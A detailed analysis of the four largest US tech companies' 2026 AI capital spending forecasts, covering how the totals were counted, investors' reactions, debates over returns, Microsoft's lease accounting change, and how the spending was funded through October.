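The four April forecasts add up to between $695 billion and $725 billion, depending on where Alphabet's and Meta's spending falls within their forecast ranges. Many headlines used the higher number, including Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026). The *Financial Times* counted $410 billion for 2025, so the forecasts imply an increase of 70% to 77%.

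The two totals differ by $30 billion because Alphabet and Meta gave ranges. Amazon and Microsoft each gave a single figure, which Amazon qualified with "about" and Microsoft with "roughly", so the real uncertainty was wider than $30 billion. If both companies missed their figures by 5% in the same direction, the total would change by almost $20 billion.

### Other totals in circulation

On the evening of the results, The Next Web's *Alphabet and Amazon outpace Meta in AI* (2026) cited unspecified industry estimates that the four companies and Apple were on track to spend more than $650 billion in total. This was true but out of date, since the four had just forecast at least $695 billion between them. The number probably dates from February, when Bloomberg Government gave about $650 billion for the four alone. Fortune's *The $665 billion question* (2026) also used a total that fits the forecasts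 from before the results better than the ones after.

The $700 billion figure is rounded. Soni and Sophia of Reuters wrote that spending would surpass $700 billion, and Goldman used both "nearly $700 billion" and "could surpass $700 billion" in the same article. Both phrases fit a range of $695–725 billion. Using the midpoints of Alphabet's and Meta's ranges gives a total of $710 billion, which is a better central estimate than $725 billion because the latter assumes that both companies spend the maximum.

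The earlier totals varied even more, so the apparent size of the April increase depends on which one a writer used for comparison. Soni and Sophia compared the new total with "around $600 billion", which implies a jump of more than $100 billion. The Decoder used $610 billion. Five days before the results, Otto (2026) reported in *Microsoft and Meta earnings previews* that analysts' consensus for the large cloud and data center companies was $622 billion, but her 2025 base of $379 billion suggests a narrower count.

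### The rise from $670 billion

*The Only Number That Matters For 'Magnificent 7' Earnings This Week* (Udland, 2026) gives the most useful starting figure because it explains the calculation. Udland added the high ends of Alphabet's and Meta's forecast ranges, Amazon's forecast, and four times Microsoft's latest quarterly spending.

| Company | High-end estimate, April 28 | High-end forecast, April 29 | Change |
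|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $200 billion | $0 |
| Alphabet | $185 billion | $190 billion | +$5 billion |
| Meta | $135 billion | $145 billion | +$10 billion |
| Microsoft | $150 billion (four times the last quarter of 2025) | $190 billion | +$40 billion |
| Total | $670 billion | $725 billion | +$55 billion |

The arithmetic is correct, and Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026) used about the same figure for Microsoft when it reported the new total. Companies that already had forecasts therefore raised them by a combined $15 billion. The other $40 billion, nearly three quarters of the rise, came from replacing an outside estimate for Microsoft with the company's own number.

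That $40 billion is a poor measure of how much Microsoft changed its plans. Multiplying one quarter's spending by four assumes that spending stays flat, but Microsoft's quarterly capex had risen by about 75% during 2025. The increase also depends on which quarter is used. Microsoft spent $31.9 billion in January–March 2026, and multiplying that by four gives about $128 billion, which would have made the increase $62 billion.

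Still, analysts who had modeled Microsoft's spending in more detail had also expected, on average, $35–38 billion less than the $190 billion Microsoft forecast. Tech Brew's *Big tech’s AI spending problem is getting bigger* (2026) wrongly reported that Microsoft had raised an earlier projection.

### How much of the total is higher prices

Only Microsoft and Meta indicated how much of their forecasts came from higher prices for the same parts. Microsoft put the amount at about $25 billion. Zuckerberg attributed most of Meta's $10 billion increase to component costs, which implies $5–10 billion. The two amounts total about $30–35 billion, or 4–5% of the $725 billion.

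Without the disclosed price increases, the four companies' spending would still have grown by 68–70% from 2025, so the increases explain little of the year's growth. They would account for more than half of the $55 billion rise in the estimates, but only if Udland's $150 billion figure for Microsoft included none of the $25 billion. It may have included some, since memory prices were already rising in late 2025.

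The $30–35 billion is probably too low, because Alphabet and Amazon buy memory in the same market and gave no figure. Meta's amount covers only changes after January, Microsoft did not state the baseline for its amount, and both include inflation only in components. Meta also blamed competition for land, power and skilled workers, according to a *Financial Times* report carried by *The Irish Times*.

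Higher prices made up 13% of Microsoft's forecast. If they made up the same share of all four forecasts, the total would be about $95 billion. This rough estimate is likely to be too high, because Amazon also spends on warehouses and delivery, and Microsoft's share may not be typical even for data centers. But Amazon added $20 billion to its forecast in July because of memory, which suggests that the true figure was well above $35 billion.

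Hood said she gave the $25 billion figure for higher prices to help analysts judge volumes, and that the increases fell more heavily on short-lived assets such as servers and chips. If those assets stayed at two thirds of capex, they would make up about $127 billion of Microsoft's forecast. If all $25 billion fell on them, the same equipment would have cost about $102 billion at the earlier prices, so Microsoft would be paying roughly a quarter more for it.

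### Share prices on April 29 and 30

All four companies reported after the market closed on Wednesday, April 29. Their shares traded that evening and again early Thursday, and prices moved so much that accounts written a few hours apart contradict one another.

| Company | Wednesday evening | Thursday, before the market opened | Thursday, early trading | Thursday's close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | +7% | over +6% | over +6% | +9.97% |
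| Amazon | +3% | +2.6% | about −1% | +0.77% |
| Microsoft | flat | −1.8% | −3% | −3.93% |
| Meta | −6% | nearly −9% | nearly −10% | −8.55% |

The evening prices come from The Irish Times, and the premarket prices come from Soni and Sophia. The early trading prices come from a later version of the Reuters story, published by Telecomlive as *Google Cloud pulls ahead as Big Tech’s AI bet swells*. The closing prices come from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). Alphabet's closing price is for its GOOG shares, one of its two listed classes.

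Accounts of how investors responded conflict mostly over Amazon, because its shares changed direction several times. Hyerczyk (2026) reported in *Nasdaq 100*, less than two hours after the market closed on Wednesday, that three of the four stocks were trading lower, including Amazon. Later that evening Amazon was up 3%. On Thursday morning it was down again, which led Tech Brew to conclude that Wall Street had rewarded only Alphabet, but it finished the day slightly higher.

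Microsoft's shares also fell at first on Wednesday, then recovered when Hood forecast Azure growth of 39–40% for the next quarter, above the 36.7% analysts had expected. Jackson (2026) wrote in *Alphabet leads Mag 7 earnings as AI revenues accelerate across Big Tech* that Microsoft "closed flat", which fits the evening session but not Thursday's close.

Thursday's closing prices are a better measure of investors' response than the evening prices, because far more shares trade during the regular session and investors had had a night to study the results. Two of the four stocks closed higher and two closed lower.

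The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 1.0% that day to a record close of 7,209, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 4/30/2026* (2026). Amazon's gain was slightly smaller than the index's, so it is hard to read as investors' approval or disapproval. Microsoft's 3.93% fall left it about 4.9 percentage points behind the index.

Alphabet's rise was by far the largest of the four movements in dollars. The Irish Times reported that a 7% gain would value the company at $4.3 trillion, which implies a value of about $4.0 trillion before the results. A 10% gain was therefore worth about $400 billion. Meta's evening drop had put it on course to lose $113 billion, and its loss was larger by the close. Although Meta's shares fell, investors as a group did not turn against AI spending that day.

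### Whether investors rewarded cloud revenue

The common explanation for the split was that investors favored companies whose spending was already producing revenue, above all from cloud customers. Soni and Sophia gave this explanation, and The Next Web similarly called cloud growth a revenue signal and Meta's internal infrastructure a cost.

Alphabet's shares rose 10% after Google Cloud's growth far exceeded expectations, while shares in Meta, which had no cloud business, fell 8.55%. Bloomberg attributed the difference to the ability of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft to rent out any capacity they turned out not to need. This is a better explanation than investors simply wanting revenue from AI, because Meta had such revenue too. AI was improving its advertising and contributing to its 33% revenue growth, the fastest of the four.

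The fall in Microsoft's shares is harder to explain, because Azure's 40% growth beat expectations, its forecast for the next quarter beat them by more, and the company could rent out spare capacity as easily as Alphabet. Amazon's shares did no better than the market, although its cloud growth had also picked up.

Expectations partly explain this. The Next Web reported that analysts had expected AWS to grow 26%, slightly less than the 28% it achieved. Matt Britzman, an analyst at the British investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, told Jackson that some investors had hoped for closer to 30%. Both companies' shares had also risen before the results. Microsoft's had gained 18% in a month, so the price may already have reflected good news on Azure.

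Unexpected spending seems to have mattered to investors as much as cloud growth. Microsoft's forecast was 23–25% above what analysts had predicted, while the middle of Alphabet's range was only 3% above their estimate and Amazon's forecast had not changed. Amazon's shares had fallen sharply in February, when its $200 billion forecast was a surprise, but they did not do so when it repeated the figure in April. Soni and Sophia thought repeating it somewhat reassured investors.

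On this account, Alphabet had a large cloud surprise and a small spending surprise, Microsoft had a small cloud surprise and a large spending surprise, and Amazon had little of either. Meta had no cloud growth to offset a higher budget. The account fits all four closing prices, but four companies on one day are far too few to establish it. Each company also had other news that day. Meta's user numbers had fallen, it warned of possible losses from disputes over children's safety, and Zuckerberg was vague about when its next AI models would arrive. Alphabet's search revenue rose 19%, which eased a long-standing fear that chatbots would take its advertising business.

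Later results did not consistently fit the cloud explanation. In late July Microsoft's shares had their best day since 2008 (Associated Press' *Microsoft's best day in markets since 2008* (2026)), while Meta's fell 8%. Dec Mullarkey of the asset manager SLC Management blamed Meta's fall partly on its lack of a clear plan to rent out computing power, according to 金融界's *四大科技巨头AI资本开支突破万亿美元 今年计划投入7450亿美元* (2026). But in October Microsoft's shares slipped despite Azure growth of 48%, and Alphabet's fell more than 12% after it reported disappointing revenue and negative free cash flow (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026)).

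### The argument over returns

Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told the *Financial Times* that recent revenue growth suggested the companies could afford their spending, and that "the bear thesis is garbage". On Microsoft's earnings call, he said that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all showing higher margins, and asked what investors were missing when they worried that AI would be expensive.

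Hood answered that Microsoft's AI business had better margins than its cloud business had at the same stage. She credited usage-based pricing, free access to OpenAI's technology, Microsoft's own chips, and efficiency work. She gave no figure for AI margins. On the same call, she forecast that Microsoft's cloud gross margin would fall from 66% to about 64% in the next quarter.

First-quarter results allow a rough check of Thill's claim about revenue. The cloud divisions of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft brought in about $24 billion more revenue than a year earlier, or $96 billion at an annual rate. The three companies planned to spend up to $580 billion in 2026. If all of that spending depreciated as Microsoft's does, it would eventually add $75–80 billion a year to their expenses.

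Another year of equal cloud growth would cover that depreciation but leave only around $20 billion for electricity, staff and other costs. The real position was better because part of the spending supports Search, YouTube and Amazon's stores, and some older equipment will stop depreciating. Cloud growth was also speeding up. Thill's case is reasonable, but it relies on future growth as well as the revenue the companies had just reported.

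Reported profits support his view less strongly. Alphabet's net income rose 81% to $62.6 billion, but The Next Web pointed out that this included a $36.9 billion unrealized gain on its investments. That gain does not show whether data centers earn back their cost.

Mullarkey was concerned about Meta in particular. He said investors feared that Zuckerberg's "once capital-light money machine may be morphing into a capital-intensive incinerator". The "capital-intensive" part is hard to dispute. Meta's capex was 35% of its revenue in the first quarter. To meet its forecast, it still had to spend $35–42 billion a quarter, or about 60–70% of the revenue it expected in the second quarter. Spending at that rate leaves much less cash for shareholders or for a bad year.

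Britzman thought the market was treating more spending as "an automatic negative" even though Meta's business was doing well. He said the increase was modest, because the top of Meta's forecast range had risen by only $10 billion, and that the company was already earning strong returns on its AI spending. He was right that the increase was modest, but Mullarkey was objecting to the whole budget, which could double in a year.

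Some defenders of the spending pointed to the danger of investing too little. Daniel Newman, who runs the technology research firm Futurum Group, told Reuters that large cloud companies see under-investing as "an extinction-level risk". That may well be how their executives think, but it is a poor argument that the spending will earn good returns, because it gives every company a reason to spend heavily even if the industry as a whole builds too much. Goldman reported that some investors feared such an overbuild.

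Keith Weiss, a Morgan Stanley analyst, said on Microsoft's call that his bank's surveys of corporate technology chiefs showed enthusiasm for Microsoft but no increase in expected technology budgets, and that the economy was not growing much faster either. He asked who was paying for all this, which may be the hardest question for the industry.

Nadella replied that customers would pay for AI agents because the agents cut the cost of a task, such as customer service, or brought in more revenue. If he is right, companies could pay for AI out of what they save elsewhere, and their technology budgets would not limit their spending on it. He did not estimate those savings. Much of the new contracted revenue at Amazon and Microsoft came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which can keep paying for computing only if enough of their own customers find that the savings are real, or if investors keep funding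 them in the meantime.

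## The July 2026 revisions

All four companies changed their 2026 capital spending forecasts when they reported second-quarter results between July 22 and July 30. Amazon and Alphabet raised theirs, and Meta raised only the bottom of its range. Microsoft still planned to build as much as before, but it lowered its figure by $15 billion because a change in how it accounts for buildings moved some leases out of capital spending.

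| Company | April forecast | July forecast | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $200 billion | about $220 billion | higher memory costs |
| Alphabet | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion | mainly faster delivery of capacity |
| Meta | $125–145 billion | $130–145 billion | none in its results release |
| Microsoft | about $190 billion | about $175 billion | longer building lives, so fewer finance leases |
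| Total | $695–725 billion | $720–745 billion | |

### Amazon: memory prices

Jassy told investors on July 30 that higher memory costs had raised Amazon's forecast by $20 billion, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). VectorShift's summary of the same call (2026) still gives the old figure of roughly $200 billion.

Amazon had spent $96.3 billion by the end of June, so its old forecast left $103.7 billion for the second half of the year and its new one left $123.7 billion. If higher memory prices explain the whole $20 billion difference, Amazon expected to pay up to 19% more for the equipment and buildings it had already planned. The increase was smaller if higher prices had already added to its spending in the first half.

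Fortune reported that Jassy said Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, even at $220 billion, and that he expected the same in 2027. Amazon may recover some of the cost from customers, since it told analysts that new contracts would reflect rising component prices, according to StatementDog's summary. Customers who signed earlier may not have to pay more, which would leave Amazon to cover the extra cost of serving them.

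Jassy also explained how quickly Amazon expects to earn the money back, in more detail than in his April letter. Amazon starts paying for a data center about two years before it can install servers there, and then uses the building for 30 years or more. It buys servers and networking equipment only a few months before they go into use. That equipment pays for itself in a little under three years on average, and the servers last at least five or six years. Most of Amazon's AI capacity was going to customers on contracts of at least five years.

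On those figures, $10 billion of servers and networking equipment would bring in at least $3.3 billion a year, or nearly $17 billion over a five-year contract. The surplus of almost $7 billion would have to help pay for the building. If the equipment cost 10% more and the customer's price stayed the same, the payback period would rise from 3 years to 3.3, and the surplus would fall to less than $6 billion.

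Jassy added that Amazon would not buy the servers if demand did not appear. On Microsoft's call, Moerdler asked how the company would protect itself if the industry had built too much, and Hood gave a similar answer. She said GPUs and CPUs were the largest part of the cost and had fairly short lead times, so Microsoft could slow its purchases, and that it could also delay construction. Both answers are reasonable for equipment a company has not yet ordered, but the company is less protected once it has signed long-term supply contracts.

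### Alphabet: earlier delivery

Alphabet's purchase commitments and other contractual obligations rose from $332.4 billion at the end of March to $811.0 billion at the end of June, according to its quarterly filing. About $610 billion of the June total was long-term. The new commitments make the large increase in capital spending that Alphabet expected in 2027 more credible and harder to reverse.

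Ashkenazi attributed the $15 billion increase for 2026 mainly to "an acceleration in the delivery of capacity to meet growing demand", according to a transcript from AllMind (2026). In April she had cited only Intersect. Earlier delivery suggests that Alphabet brought some spending forward from 2027, but she did not say how much, or whether higher component prices contributed to the increase.

Even with faster deliveries, Alphabet was short of computing capacity, so it planned to rent more from other companies in the third quarter while it finished its own data centers. Probably for this purpose, it signed a short-term lease in June that committed it to about $5.8 billion, starting in the third quarter. Short-term rent does not count as capex, so the forecast leaves out part of Alphabet's spending on computing capacity.

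Ashkenazi warned that the rented capacity would modestly reduce profit margins. Pichai argued that it was still worthwhile because renting for six months, though possibly very expensive, could let Alphabet keep a large customer whose contract would be profitable over several years.

### Meta: a higher minimum

Meta's results release said only that the company had narrowed its range. Meta kept the top at $145 billion and raised the bottom.

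Meta's accounts suggest why it could do so. It paid $49.1 billion for property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but the value of these assets grew by about $62 billion before depreciation. As in the first quarter, much of the difference was probably equipment and construction that Meta had not yet paid for.

Meta also raised the low end of its forecast for total 2026 expenses from $162 billion to $165 billion, which it attributed to $2.4 billion of legal charges. It again did not say that the higher minimum for capex would affect expenses in 2026.

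### How Microsoft's forecast fell without a cut

On July 1, the start of its fiscal 2027, Microsoft extended the estimated useful life of its data centers and office buildings from 15 years to 25. Hood said the new estimate reflected how long the company had used such buildings and expected to use them. The estimate is not unusually long, since Jassy put the life of Amazon's data centers at 30 years or more, and Platformonomics reported in October that Alphabet depreciates its data centers over seven to 40 years.

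The change cuts yearly depreciation on a new $1.5 billion building from $100 million to $60 million. Hood expected a minimal benefit to operating income in fiscal 2027. Most of Microsoft's depreciation comes from servers, whose useful lives did not change.

The larger effect was on leases, since Microsoft's capex includes finance leases but not operating leases. Under one of several tests in US accounting rules, a lease is a finance lease if it covers the major part of the asset's remaining economic life. Companies commonly take "the major part" to mean 75% or more.

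In the earlier example, a company rents a data center for 15 years under a lease valued at $1.5 billion. Suppose the building is new and the company uses its own estimate of the building's useful life for the test.

| | Building life of 15 years | Building life of 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lease term as a share of building life | 100% | 60% |
| Result at the 75% threshold | finance lease | operating lease, unless it meets another test |
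| Microsoft's capex when the lease begins | $1.5 billion | $0 |
| Shortest lease that reaches the threshold | 11.25 years | 18.75 years |

The building, rent and landlord are the same in both columns. Only leases of between 11.25 and 18.75 years can change category.

A 15-year lease can still be a finance lease. The test uses the building's remaining life, so if a building with a 25-year life is already five years old, a 15-year lease reaches 75% of the 20 years left. The lease term also includes any renewal the tenant is reasonably certain to choose. With a five-year renewal, a 15-year lease on a new building has a 20-year term, or 80% of the building's life.

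A lease that falls short of 75% is still a finance lease if it meets any one of four other tests:

- The tenant becomes the owner when the lease ends.
- The tenant has an option to buy the building and is reasonably certain to use it.
- The present value of the payments, plus any value the tenant guarantees the building will have at the end, is substantially all of what the building is worth. Companies commonly take this to mean 90% or more.
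- The building is so specialized that the landlord would have no other use for it afterward.

The present value test could easily affect how a data center lease is classified. If the lease payments are worth $1.5 billion today and the building is worth $1.8 billion, the payments cover 83% of its value, and the lease can be an operating lease. If the building is worth $1.6 billion, they cover 94%, and the lease is a finance lease however long the building lasts.

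Hood said that "more of" Microsoft's future data center leases would become operating leases. This reclassification lowered the company's capital spending forecast for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion. She said its expectations for capital investment that year had otherwise not changed.

The change applies to leases that begin after June, so the whole $15 billion comes out of the second half of the year. On its earnings calls, Microsoft reported $17.8 billion of finance leases for the second half of 2025. It had probably planned a similar amount or more for the second half of 2026, since some leases beyond the $15 billion would remain finance leases. The effect could be larger in later years, because many of the $196.6 billion of leases that Microsoft had signed but not begun by March could now start as operating leases.

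The change also lowers free cash flow, even though it lowers capex. Principal payments on a finance lease count as repaying debt, so Microsoft's free cash flow does not include them. Rent on an operating lease reduces operating cash flow, and therefore free cash flow. In the example, the switch removes $1.5 billion from capex in the first year but lowers free cash flow by $100 million in each of the 15 years. If $15 billion of leases worked the same way, free cash flow would be about $1 billion a year lower.

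### A like-for-like total

The reported forecasts rose by $20–25 billion between April and July, from $695–725 billion to $720–745 billion. Adding back the $15 billion of leases that Microsoft reclassified gives a July total of $735–760 billion, which is $35–40 billion more than in April. The reported totals therefore leave out about 40% of the increase. Subtracting the leases from the April total instead lowers it to $680–710 billion and gives the same increase. The adjusted increase could be off by a few billion dollars because Microsoft rounded both of its forecasts.

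Platformonomics compared the unadjusted $720–745 billion with a January total of more than $640 billion. The January total included an estimate for Microsoft based on its old treatment of leases, so the comparison understates the rise.

The adjusted total is also better to compare with 2025, when Microsoft still counted these leases as capex. It is 79–85% above the *Financial Times* count of $410 billion for that year, while the reported total is 76–82% above it.

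The new figure is more useful, however, for comparing Microsoft with the other companies, because Amazon and Alphabet exclude finance leases from capex and Microsoft's total now includes fewer of them.

Amazon's extra spending on memory made up at least half of the like-for-like increase. The rest, $15–20 billion, came from Alphabet and Meta. Amazon's extra spending, added to the $30–35 billion that Microsoft and Meta had indicated in April, brought the disclosed cost of higher prices to $50–55 billion, or about 7% of the adjusted total. Alphabet had still not said how much higher prices added to its spending.

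### Second-quarter spending

The four companies spent about $170.1 billion on capex from April to June, 30% more than the $130.65 billion they spent in the first quarter. Both totals use the same measures, and Microsoft's lease change had not yet taken effect. Amazon paid $54.2 billion for property and equipment and received $1.1 billion from related sales and incentives, so its net spending was $53.1 billion (Amazon, 2026).

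| Company | April–June 2026 | Change on previous quarter | Change on a year earlier | Share of July forecast spent by June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $53.1 billion | +23% | +69% | 44% |
| Alphabet | $44.9 billion | +26% | +100% | 39–41% |
| Microsoft | $41.0 billion | +29% | +69% | 42% |
| Meta | $31.1 billion | +57% | +83% | 35–39% |
| Total | $170.1 billion | +30% | +79% | 40–42% |

The increase was spread much more evenly across the four companies than in the first quarter, when spending fell at Microsoft and Meta. Microsoft spent $41.0 billion, in line with Hood's forecast of more than $40 billion. That included $5.6 billion of finance leases, and about two thirds of the total again went to short-lived assets.

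In the first half of 2026, the four companies spent $300.7 billion, or 40–42% of their July forecasts. They had spent about 42% of their 2025 total by the same point that year, so their pace was fairly normal. To meet the forecasts, they had to average $210–222 billion in each of the last two quarters, up to 31% more than in the second quarter. Meta again needed the steepest increase, from $31.1 billion in the second quarter to $40–47 billion in each of the last two.

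### Alphabet's June funding plan

On June 1, seven weeks before it raised its forecast, Alphabet announced that it would sell $80 billion of stock. It told investors in a presentation that it would pay for its investments with operating cash flow, debt and the new equity. At the time, it was still forecasting capex of $180–190 billion for 2026.

Under the plan, Alphabet would sell $30 billion of stock through banks and $10 billion directly to the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway. It could also sell up to $40 billion gradually on the open market. Investors wanted more stock than the banks had offered, so Alphabet increased the bank sale to about $35 billion and the expected total to about $85 billion.

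| Part of the plan | Announced on June 1 | Raised by June 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale through banks | $30 billion | $39.5 billion |
| Sale to Berkshire Hathaway | $10 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Gradual sales on the open market | up to $40 billion | $0 |
| Total | $80 billion | $49.5 billion |

The sale through banks brought in $39.5 billion, more than the revised $35 billion, probably because the banks used an option to sell extra shares. Common shares raised $20.5 billion, and preferred stock that pays a 6.25% dividend and must later convert into common shares raised $19.0 billion. The dividend will cost Alphabet about $1.2 billion a year until the stock converts. The common shares Alphabet sold, including those sold to Berkshire, added less than 1% to the number outstanding.

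The $80–85 billion figure overstates the new money for data centers. According to Alphabet's filing, the $40 billion of gradual sales is mainly to cover taxes on stock that employees receive. Those sales would still help fund data centers indirectly, because Alphabet has been paying these taxes from its own cash.

Doug Anmuth of JP Morgan asked Ashkenazi in July how she weighed debt against equity. She said Alphabet looks first at cash from operations, then at debt, and had sold stock to keep its balance sheet strong. Its debt had grown from about $16 billion to about $100 billion in a year. She did not plan to sell stock beyond the gradual program.

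Alphabet may not have needed the stock sale to pay for its 2026 capex. Its July forecast left $114–124 billion to spend in the second half, and operating cash flow in the second half of 2025 was about $101 billion. If operating cash flow had kept growing at the first half's rate of 33%, it would have covered the spending. The proceeds were probably more important for 2027, though they also gave Alphabet extra cash when free cash flow was negative in the third quarter.

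### How the other companies covered the cost

The four companies' operations brought in slightly more cash in the second quarter than they spent on capex, but only because of Microsoft.

| Company | Operating cash flow | Capex paid in cash | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $39.1 billion | $44.9 billion | −$5.9 billion |
| Amazon | $45.4 billion | $53.1 billion | −$7.7 billion |
| Meta | $31.9 billion | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
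| Microsoft | $55.4 billion | $35.8 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Total | about $172 billion | about $165 billion | about $7 billion |

Amazon also spent $24.4 billion on acquisitions and stakes in other companies during the quarter. It borrowed $13.6 billion of long-term debt, after borrowing $53.4 billion in the first quarter, and drew down its cash by nearly $24 billion. Jassy repeated his April warning that the spending would reduce free cash flow at first. If operating cash flow grew by 33% in 2026, as it had in the 12 months to June, it would be about $34 billion less than the $220 billion capital spending forecast.

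Meta borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter and again bought back no shares. It was also sharing the cost of some data centers with outside investors. Verdict (2026) reported that Meta and the asset manager BlackRock had announced a joint venture to develop and own a data center. Platformonomics later described projects in Louisiana and Texas in which Meta has a 20% stake. Meta will contribute 20% of their expected $41 billion cost and rent the finished data centers from 2028 and 2029. The other investors' share, about $33 billion, should therefore stay out of Meta's capex during construction.

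Microsoft paid for its equipment from operating cash flow and returned $10.2 billion to shareholders. Hood expected free cash flow to remain positive in fiscal 2027, even though she expected capex to rise.

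## The October 2026 results and what remained to be spent

The forecasts changed little in October. Amazon still expected to spend about $220 billion in 2026 and Alphabet $195–205 billion. Meta raised the bottom of its range again, to $135 billion, and Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion. Together the companies forecast $720–740 billion, compared with $720–745 billion in July.

Fitzgerald, on Platformonomics, counted more than $210 billion of capital spending from July to September, 22% more than in the previous quarter and 84% more than a year earlier. His total for the first nine months was more than $515 billion. Both counts include Amazon's finance leases, which Amazon leaves out of its forecast. The nine-month total was probably about $509 billion by the definitions the companies use in their forecasts.

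| Company | April forecast | October forecast | Spent January–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $200 billion | about $220 billion | about $173 billion (estimate) |
| Alphabet | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion | $132.0 billion |
| Meta | $125–145 billion | $135–145 billion | $85.8 billion |
| Microsoft | about $190 billion | about $170 billion (about $185 billion by April's accounting) | $118.1 billion |
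| Total | $695–725 billion | $720–740 billion ($735–755 billion by April's accounting) | about $509 billion |

The published forecast totals rose by $15–25 billion in six months. They would have risen by $30–40 billion if Microsoft's leases had been treated as they were in April.

The Amazon figure is an estimate based on Fitzgerald's third-quarter count of $78.7 billion. His counts for the first two quarters were about $2.5 billion and $1.6 billion higher than Amazon's own. A similar difference in the third quarter would put Amazon's cash capex at $76–77 billion.

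### Late deliveries at Microsoft

Microsoft's third-quarter capex of $45.2 billion was about $5 billion below its forecast because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity. Hood expected more than $50 billion in the fourth quarter, which would bring the year to about $170 billion, according to 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长，全年资本支出约为1700亿美元*. The July forecast had implied about the same amount for the fourth quarter, so the full-year forecast fell only because of the third-quarter shortfall.

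Some of the late capacity consists of contracts to use other cloud companies' GPUs. 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), citing Business Insider, reported that these contracts slipped into the first half of 2027. Microsoft evidently counts at least part of this rented capacity as capex rather than as an ordinary expense, because Hood listed the delayed capacity among the things that would raise capex in early 2027.

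The contracts it counts are probably finance leases. Microsoft depreciates GPUs over six years, so a five-year contract for a particular set of new GPUs would cover 83% of their life, above the usual 75% threshold for a finance lease. The accounting change in July would not affect such a contract because it lengthened only the lives of buildings.

Microsoft's new finance leases rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $7.4 billion in the third, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, although the accounting change should have reduced them. Equipment leases are a likely reason, since the share of capex spent on short-lived assets also rose, from about two thirds to about three quarters.

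The cut is poor evidence of weaker demand. Hood said demand still exceeded supply (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). She also expected Azure to grow 49–50% in the fourth quarter, excluding exchange rate changes, with more efficient use of existing equipment helping to make up for the missing GPUs.

In early November, Bloomberg and CNBC reported that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). IREN, one of Microsoft's suppliers, had moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue into 2027. If the review led Microsoft to drop any of the delayed contracts, that would mainly affect its 2027 capex, because the 2026 forecast no longer included them.

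### What the fourth quarter had to bring

Each company's third-quarter capital spending was its largest so far. The table compares that spending with what the company had to spend from October to December to meet its forecast, using the measure that the company forecasts.

| Company | July–September | Needed in October–December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $76–77 billion (estimate) | about $47 billion | about −40% |
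| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $63–73 billion | +23–42% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $49–59 billion | +41–70% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $52 billion | +15% |
| Total | about $208 billion | $211–231 billion | +1–11% |

The four-company total looks easy to reach only because it includes Amazon. The other three companies had to raise their combined spending by 25–40% in a single quarter.

Meta needed the steepest increase in spending, as it had all year. To reach even the bottom of its range, it had to spend $14 billion more in the fourth quarter than in the third, and its largest quarterly increase in 2026 had been about $11 billion. Meta still chose to raise that minimum with about ten weeks of the year left, so it must have been fairly sure of its deliveries and the bills coming due.

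The higher minimum again had little effect on Meta's expense forecast. Meta raised that forecast to $175–179 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings*, but the new range includes a $9.9 billion legal charge. Without the charge, the range would be about $165–169 billion, the same as in July.

Alphabet had to spend $12–22 billion more than in the third quarter. In 2025 its capex rose by about 16% from the third quarter to the fourth, so even the bottom of its range called for a faster finish. About 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and 35% to data centers. (The 60/40 split it gave in April put networking equipment with the data centers, so the two splits are not comparable.)

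Amazon could meet its forecast by spending far less than it had in the third quarter, even though Jassy had said in July that it would be short of capacity through 2027. The timing of payments may explain this. Amazon had built up large unpaid bills for equipment in 2025 and early 2026, and it probably paid many of them in the third quarter. By Fitzgerald's count, the value of what AWS added, including unpaid equipment, rose only 18% from the previous quarter, while Amazon's payments and finance leases rose 44%.

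Alternatively, Amazon's $220 billion forecast may have been too low. If Amazon spent as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for the year would be about $250 billion, and the four companies' combined total would be $750–770 billion. But Amazon repeated its forecast on October 29, four weeks into the quarter, when it should have had a good idea of what it owed, so a moderate overshoot seems more likely than one of $30 billion. In any case, the uncertainty about Amazon's spending is several times larger than Microsoft's $5 billion cut.

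### The cost in cash

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more on capex in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

Alphabet's free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) puts its capex at 121% of its operating cash flow. The second quarter had been the first in the company's history with negative free cash flow, according to Fortune (2026).

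Alphabet said it also used cash in the quarter to pay a European Commission fine and to build up inventory for the TPU systems it had agreed to sell. The fine should not recur. Alphabet should recover the cash spent on inventory when customers pay for the systems, mostly in 2027, but the inventory could keep growing until then if Alphabet signs more such contracts.

Alphabet's cash shortfall was likely to grow in the fourth quarter. Capex of $63–73 billion would be roughly 50–70% more than the $42 billion that its operations brought in during the third quarter. Alphabet had prepared for this by selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock, several times what it needed to cover the third-quarter shortfall. The stock was probably sold as part of the gradual sales it had announced in June.

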